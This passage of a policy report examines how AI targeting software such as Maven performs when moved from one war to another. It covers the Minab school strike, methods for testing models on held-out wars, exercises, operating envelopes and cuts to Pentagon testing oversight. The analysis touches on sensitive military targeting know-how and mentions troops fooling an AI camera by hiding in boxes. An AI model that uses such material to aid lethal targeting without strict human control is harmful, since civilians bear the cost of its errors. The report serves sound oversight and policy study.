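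Some evidence supports scepticism about land footage as well. Maven's desert-trained models did badly in the Philippines, where the landscape is much more like Taiwan's than the Donbas is. The militia ships Bryan Clark describes, which pass for fishing boats, also have no counterpart in Ukraine. Simpson and colleagues doubt that data from past wars helps much with future ones, and would presumably say the same of data from Ukraine. Their doubt goes too far for data on an object such as an S-400 launcher, but it is fair for any model that forecasts what a Chinese commander will do from what Russian commanders did.

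### Maven in the war with Iran

*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) reports that the US military has used Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the war with Iran. Staffs reportedly used it to generate and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his people get through vast quantities of information quickly, but that humans decided what to attack and when (*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express). Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

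Most of what outsiders know about the American targeting process comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg for a story published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier wars, staffs needed hours to list proposed targets and check that they served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

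Katrina Manson, also of Bloomberg, gives a higher figure in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The fivefold gain in the CSIS account also came through Manson, so the two reports are probably not independent. It is also unclear what processing a target means. It could mean detecting an object, ranking it, or preparing it for attack.

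Whatever the figure means, it measures speed, not accuracy. Suppose that 20 people, the number the 18th Airborne Corps is said to need for targeting, check the targets, each working a 12-hour shift. At 1,000 targets a day they have about 14 minutes for each, and at 5,000 just under three. If 2 percent of the proposed targets are wrong in either case, the number of wrong ones rises from 20 a day to 100. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had picked each target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

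### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By Bloomberg's count, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, on a site that had once been part of it. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) traced the change in satellite images. In 2013 the school and the base were one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and in December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in the courtyard. The article's sources said that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense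 Intelligence Agency. These were preliminary findings of the military's investigation, and later accounts agree that the record was out of date.

The reports differ on why nobody corrected the error. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officers had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. The officers' images may have been older than reported or less sharp.

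CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. In July they said senior commanders had approved some of the attacks despite warnings in the Pentagon's databases that some Iranian target records needed review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Citing the same CNN report, Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones for later.

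The role of AI is the least settled part. Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, said in March that nobody could yet rule out that AI had mistaken the school for a military target, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg gave a different account, in which the site entered Maven with its old classification already attached, so no recognition model needed to analyze the building. They criticized some Central Command staff for relying too much on Maven and expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why the staff expected this.

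A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. After the attack, Palantir added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and these have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but it might not have caught the Minab record in February, because the information that contradicted the record was in a separate system.

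In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials' accounts of a naval facility with an old label do not include a commander, though both could be true. The mission also concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with Amnesty International UK's finding that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound. The US State Department rejected the mission's report.

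The Pentagon has the fullest evidence but has not published it. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an official said in October that the investigation was continuing, while other sources said that the report was nearly complete and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the November elections. Until the report is published, the cause of the school strike and the extent to which software contributed remain unsettled.

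The evidence so far does not support blaming data from Iraq and Afghanistan for the attack. The faulty record described one place in Iran and had once been correct. In the notation used earlier, *x* was a set of coordinates, and *y* changed from "naval facility" to "school" while the database kept the old label. A paper card index would have had the same fault. The attack is therefore evidence about outdated records, which every military has, and about how quickly a staff works through them.

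Stale records are more dangerous in high-intensity conflict, however, because a staff uses many of them at once. If 1 percent of fixed sites change their use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old records are wrong. A staff that approves one compound a week can check each record before the strike, but one that attacks 1,000 targets in a day needs most of them checked in advance. Updating records of mobile targets first is sensible for finding them, but errors then accumulate in the records of fixed sites, where civilians are most likely to have moved in.

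The checks on targets had also changed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a drone could often watch a building for days before an attack, long enough to see children arrive in the morning. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to assess the risk to civilians, and their reviews became routine. Hegseth then cut most of these teams, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. According to the Los Angeles Times, no one on that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had kept the team out of planning. Nobody can say whether a review would have caught the mistake. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and looking at a recent satellite picture was surely feasible.

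No one can work out an error rate from the Minab strike. One mistake in 1,000 targets would be 0.1 percent, but only if the other 999 were correct. This mistake became known because it killed more than a hundred children. A strike on an empty warehouse that a database listed as a barracks would probably not be investigated.

### How close Iran came to being a peer

Iran contested the air far more than any insurgent group had, but mostly by attacking American bases and drones. In the first hours of the war it launched "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to an Army report quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. American and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones, but one drone reached a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers. Iran also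 shot down many Reapers over the following months. But it could not stop American forces from hitting more than 1,000 targets in a day, and it was not a peer under this report's definition.

The war has still produced data that the earlier archive lacked, such as records of large missile attacks and of drones lost to air defences. Models that help defend bases should benefit most, because Iranian missiles and drones came in numbers that no exercise could match. A familiar gap remains, however, because the records lack radar tracks of drones that went undetected, perhaps including the one that hit Port Shuaiba.

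Supporters of Maven can fairly say that it worked under fire, at a scale that Iraq never required. How much this reveals about a war with China depends on whether a system that was going to fail against China would have failed against Iran too. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Maven would work or fail against a peer. If it would work against a peer, the chance of success against Iran is 99 percent. If it would fail against a peer, the chance is still 90 percent, because Iran cannot do much to its networks. After seeing it succeed, the probability that it would work against a peer is

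0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52 percent,

barely more than before. If the second chance were 30 percent, the answer would be 77 percent. The argument is therefore about how hard a test Iran was for each part of the system. It was a serious one for the defence of bases and for drones, and a much easier one for the satellite links and headquarters in the United States on which targeting depended.

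### Pooling data from several wars

Data from one war can mislead about the next, but some lessons remain useful. The Soviet Union broke up its large tank corps in 1939, partly because of what its advisers had seen in the Spanish Civil War, and hurriedly formed new ones after Germany defeated France in 1940. German fighter pilots learned in the same war to fly in loose groups of four, a formation that served them well over France and Britain. The lesson about how pilots can best watch each other's tails evidently carried over to the next war better than the lesson about how to organise an army.

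Training on data from several wars should help a model learn patterns that hold from one war to the next. Footage from Afghanistan could teach a model that tanks are friendly, while Ukrainian footage, in which crews mostly label Russian tanks as targets, could teach it the opposite. A model trained on both has to use something other than the presence of a tank to tell friend from enemy. Similarly, filming vehicles against sand, snow and forest makes the background less useful for identifying them, so the model is less likely to rely on it.

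Pooling data from different wars can also hide real differences between them. Suppose a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb in 80 percent of the examples from Helmand but 5 percent of those from the Donbas, where he is usually a soldier digging a trench. A model trained on equal numbers of both, with no information about the place, would estimate a 42.5 percent chance of a bomb everywhere, which is far too low for Helmand and far too high for the Donbas. Developers can add the war as an input, but a new war would have no past examples. They would do better to add conditions that recur across wars, such as the distance to a front line or whether civilians still live nearby.

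The amount of footage is a poor guide to how much a pooled dataset reveals about a new war. Let τ be the standard deviation of a model's accuracy from one war to the next. Even with unlimited data from each of *W* past wars, a forecast of its accuracy in another has a standard error of

τ √(1 + 1/*W*).

If τ is 15 percentage points, the error is 21 points after one war, 17 after three and 16 after ten. Another half million hours of data from Ukraine would not reduce the error. Nobody can estimate τ from only one war. With three wars and a measured spread of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for τ runs from about 8 to 94 points, which is too wide to be of much use. The formula also assumes that the next war is a random draw from the same population, but an enemy who knows what data the models learned from will try to make that war different. Probasco expects some enemies to corrupt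 the data as well.

Varied wars do cover more ground than one, all the same. The table gives a rough judgement of what the three collections contain.

| Situation | Iraq and Afghanistan | Ukraine | Iran, 2026 | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters hidden among civilians | Plentiful | Some | Little | Possible after a landing |
| Camouflaged tanks and artillery | Almost none | Plentiful | Little | Likely after a landing |
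| Missiles fired at drones and aircraft | Rare | Plentiful | Plentiful | Very likely |
| Large missile attacks on US bases | None until 2020, then one | None | Plentiful | Very likely |
| Warships under attack | None | A few | Some, mostly one-sided | Very likely |
| Battles between modern fleets | None | None | None | Very likely |

A developer with all three collections could train a model on most of the rows, and discarding any of the collections would be a mistake. But the coverage is thinnest at sea, where a war over Taiwan would probably begin. No navy has fought a large fleet battle since 1945, so pooling the collections cannot supply footage of one with modern missiles. For that row, developers have exercises, simulations and peacetime pictures of ships.

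## Testing a model built on one war for use in another

Developers usually test a model on about a fifth of their data, chosen at random and kept out of training. If all the data comes from Afghanistan, that fifth has the same deserts, cars and unjammed cameras as the rest. The score therefore estimates only R_old, the error in the old war, and a bigger test set would only make that estimate more precise.

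Randomly splitting video frames into training and test sets can overstate a model's accuracy even for the old war. Suppose each clip supplies ten labelled frames, and developers randomly assign each frame to the training set with 80% probability and to the test set otherwise. The chance that a test frame has none of the other nine frames from its clip in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Nearly every test frame therefore has a near-copy in the training data, and a model can score well by memorising particular compounds.

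### Holding out a whole war

The remedy is to keep larger units of data together and hold one of them out of training.

| What developers hold out | What both parts still share | What a low score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Almost everything | The model fails even on near-copies |
| Whole flights | Places, seasons, enemy | It had memorised single flights |
| Whole provinces | Country, enemy, sensors | It had memorised landmarks |
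| Whole years | Country and much of the enemy | It relied on tactics that have changed |
| Iraq or Afghanistan | Irregular enemy, uncontested airspace | It relied on local landscape and habits |
| A war between regular armies | Perhaps only the type of camera | It relied on conditions peculiar to counterinsurgency |

The published results for SKYNET, Raven Sentry and the Afghan War Diary all come from the region that supplied the training data, though the study of the diary held out 2010 for testing. Maven's scores in Ukraine come closer to a test on a held-out war, but nobody planned them as one. Snow and tanks were also introduced at the same time, so the scores can't separate their effects.

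A planned test would include a second model for comparison. Suppose a model trained on Iraq is right on 92 percent of Iraqi clips and 50 percent of Ukrainian ones, while a model trained on Ukraine is right on 85 percent of Ukrainian clips it was not trained on. Things are evidently harder to recognise in Ukraine, perhaps because of nets and smoke, and this accounts for 7 of the 42 percentage points lost. The other 35 come from training on the wrong war, and training on Ukrainian data could recover roughly that much.

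Developers also have to wait until the end to test on data from the held-out war. If they try 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and score each on a different set of 100 clips, the best score will be about 69 percent by luck alone. Ukrainian data is valuable for this kind of test, but only if someone sets part of it aside before training starts.

Developers can measure how fast a model goes out of date, which Steier and colleagues call the data decay rate, by training it on one period and testing it on each later period. If accuracy starts at 90 percent and falls by one point a month, and a commander needs at least 75 percent, the model's shelf life is 15 months. Where only recent data is useful, developers also have less to train on, which limits how good the model can get. A decay rate measured over a quiet decade would badly understate how fast accuracy falls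 in the first week of a war.

### Reweighting the old data

Developers without data from a second war can try to make the old test resemble the new one. They give each clip a weight

w(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_old(*x*),

which is the weight from the earlier formula for R_new without the labels. It is therefore valid only if each input still means what it used to.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 test clips resemble combat against a peer, and planners expect such combat to make up 80 percent of the model's use. These clips are 0.5 percent of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.8/0.005 = 160. The other 9,950 each get a weight of 0.2/0.995, or about 0.2. If the model is right on 60 percent of the peer-like clips and 95 percent of the others, its unweighted accuracy is 94.8 percent and its weighted accuracy is 67 percent.

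That 67 percent depends almost entirely on 50 clips. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size,

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

the number of equally weighted clips that would be about as informative. Here Σ*w* is 10,000 and Σ*w*² is about 1,280,000, so the test is worth about 78 clips. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of peer-like clips, with the same model.

| Peer-like clips among 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Rough 95% margin of error |
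|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 779 | ±3 points |
| 50 | 160 | 78 | ±11 points |
| 5 | 1,600 | 8 | ±34 points |
| 0 | Undefined | None | No estimate |

Another 50 peer-like clips would double the effective sample size of 78, while another 100,000 clips from Helmand would leave it unchanged. The 50 clips would be much less useful if they all came from one afternoon's flight.

Weighting cannot help where the old data has no such clips. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of the cases the data covers, and cases of that kind make up a fifth of its future use. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19 percent, if it fails on all the rest, to 99 percent, if it gets them all right.

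The 80 percent share for peer combat is also a guess. The weighted score would be 77.5 percent if peer combat made up half of the model's use, and about 62 percent if it made up 95 percent. Developers would do better to report the two scores, 95 and 60 percent, separately, so that each staff can weight them for the war it expects.

Real clips don't come sorted into two kinds. A common solution is to train a second model to tell old pictures from pictures of the expected battlefield, which don't have to be labeled. If that model learned from equal numbers of both and gives an old picture a 90 percent chance of coming from the expected battlefield, the picture gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the model can sort every picture with near certainty, the two sets barely overlap and reweighting won't work. But peacetime pictures of the Taiwan Strait would show the right coast and ships without any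 smoke, wrecks or jamming, so the weights would still be fitted to the wrong conditions.

### Scarlet Dragon and what exercises add

An exercise can produce some of the clips the archive lacks. An army can park its own tanks under nets, jam its own drones and film the result. The organisers know where every vehicle is, so they can count the ones that a person labelling the footage would miss.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers practise the whole process of finding possible targets, filtering them down to lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. They start with basic simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers and testers take part, and the exercises fit into a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback.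 The corps found a small distribution shift this way, without having to fight a war. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions.

The exercises also grew. In October 2021 other services and combatant commands connected their own software and hardware to the system, and in February 2023 it added Space Force operations. NATO members joined an exercise that year. The expansion tested whether the system could use data from sensors outside its original design, which would matter in a long war as sensors are lost and replaced.

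Probasco's results are mainly about efficiency, and she leaves out details of how the Army uses the system because it is still in operation. She compares the corps's 20 targeting staff with the cell of 2,000 in 2003, when the Iraqi air force did not fly. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. Neither the staffing comparison nor the hourly goal measures how many decisions are right.

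What an exercise reveals about a peer depends on what the opposing side is allowed to do. A practice target doesn't drive away when it hears a drone, and an army controls the airspace over its own training ranges. In the joint exercise of October 2020, however, the opposing team was allowed to attack American networks, with the results General Hyten described.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack its autonomous systems as an enemy would, by fooling sensors or corrupting training data. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Such attacks are useful for finding faults but are poor evidence that none remain. If 20 tricks all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 14 percent of similar tricks would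 work, and an enemy may think of different ones.

A fair exercise also has to use the equipment troops will carry. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on small onboard devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

### Operating envelopes and recertification

Test results help prevent harm only if someone turns them into rules for use, such as an operating envelope. The US Navy has long had similar rules for its Close-in Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire on its own. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note that crews may switch on the automatic setting only under strict conditions and by a set procedure, and they want comparable rules for decision-support software.

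The table gives an envelope for an invented vehicle detector that developers have tested only on drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan.

| Condition | Tested range | What the staff does outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Height of camera | 3,000 to 8,000 metres | Analysts check every detection |
| Ground | Desert and dry farmland | No automatic ranking until the model passes a test on local images |
| Vehicles | Uncovered cars and lorries | An empty screen does not count as evidence that an area is clear |
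| Satellite navigation | Unjammed | Analysts confirm positions from landmarks |

Current American requirements are more general. By law, weapons must be field-tested "under realistic combat conditions" to show how they would work for typical military users. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler thinks that wording is deliberately loose and noted in August 2026 that an update was due by September. Neither quoted phrase specifies how closely the test data must match the expected war, although a desert range that is realistic for one war can be misleading for another.

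Probasco and colleagues propose more specific rules, which are recommendations from a research centre, not official policy:

- Commanders would authorise a system for a particular time, place and context, and could withdraw it as conditions changed.
- Operators would train on its limitations, and those involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination.
- Units would renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with testers and data scientists.
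- A designated officer in each unit would record software faults and user mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents.

A front can move from farmland into forest within days, so a model should be retested whenever conditions cross a limit in its envelope, as well as at each scheduled renewal. Staffs can catch some unforeseen changes by checking a random sample of the model's output. If a detector's reports are normally right 90 percent of the time and analysts check 100 of them a day, they will find 17 or more errors by chance on about one day in 49. If its accuracy drops to 75 percent, they will find that many on 98 percent of days. This check catches false detections but not missed vehicles, so analysts also have to examine images in which the model found nothing. For places far behind the front, they may have no way to learn what was actually there.

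A unit that finds a fault in the model can have it retrained, as RAND also recommends for its forecasts of part failures. Testers then need to repeat the old tests on the new version, because fixing one problem can create another. Steckler cites self-driving cars that swerved so aggressively after their developers trained them on crash data that they crashed more often.

Sampling of this kind does not work for a predicted enemy plan. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, suggests that staffs instead review the whole arrangement of people and software in each decision cycle. They would ask whether it still represents the situation accurately, offers plausible explanations and helps them change course in time. This could reveal gradual drift, but the reviewers' judgement may be as outdated as the model.

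Commanders can switch off a faulty model only if their staff can work without it. At the pace of the 2003 cell, 20 people would do about a hundredth of the work. Pfaff warns that reliance on AI can erode skills that are hard to regain, and that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Exercises with the software turned off would maintain those skills and show commanders how many targets their staff could handle without it.

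### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The office oversees the services' tests and independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. He expected this to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

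The office has since recovered some posts and had 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The cyber assessment programme had nine posts, down from ten before the order, while land warfare had five, down from 19. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled.

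Fast-moving programmes get the least attention. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a streamlined route meant to field equipment sooner. Its staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. They also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which a test for a peer war would need. According to Military Times, GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of faulty equipment reaching troops.

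More staff would not fix gaps in the Pentagon's test policies. In a separate review, GAO found that the policies for most major weapons largely left out repeated testing and repeated feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases covered both somewhat better.

Outsiders also now have less information about testing. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without such reports, it is hard to find out whether a test resembled war with a peer.

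### Fielding before the data exists

Supporters of rapid fielding can argue that representative data on a war with China may not exist until that war starts. A rule that forbids using a model until such data exists would leave troops without it in the opening battles. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

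Some history supports Steckler's argument. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles, a delay that he says led to hundreds of deaths. Long testing also doesn't guarantee a useful product. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019, and five years later the Navy decided to get rid of it. Ukraine has cut the approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise.

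Opponents reply that early fielding only moves the test into combat, where failures harm troops and civilians. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, but limited early testing left them unprepared for Russian jamming, and they underperformed in Ukraine. In the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Two former directors of testing have warned that cuts to the test office could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

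Much of the disagreement comes down to the cost of failure. Let *q* be the chance that a model works in the new war, *B* the benefit if it does and *H* the harm if it does not. Using it beats leaving it behind when *qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*, that is, when

*q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a failure does a tenth as much harm as a success does good, as might be true of a cheap drone, the chance of success, *q*, has to exceed only about 9 percent. If a failure does nine times as much harm, *q* has to exceed 90 percent. Another test is worth the delay only if its result could move *q* across the threshold.

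A soldier described Ukraine's rule to Steckler: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That rule suits equipment that is cheap and fails visibly. A drone crew can see its drone miss, but a staff may never learn that a model overlooked a launcher or ranked the wrong building first, so the staff would not know when to stop using it. Steckler accepts field testing by users for cheap, narrow systems but wants much closer scrutiny of those that carry out complex operations. Steckler's position is better, and the same reasoning applies to targeting models, which need close scrutiny even though software is cheap to copy.

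A force can also run an unproven model without acting on its output. Analysts work as before while the software processes the same data, and testers later compare the results. This produces representative test data from the first day of a war and requires only some computing power and the testers' time. However, the staff works without the model's help during the test, which may cover the most important days of a short war.

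Commanders sometimes decide for themselves whether to use new AI software in combat. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using it in combat.
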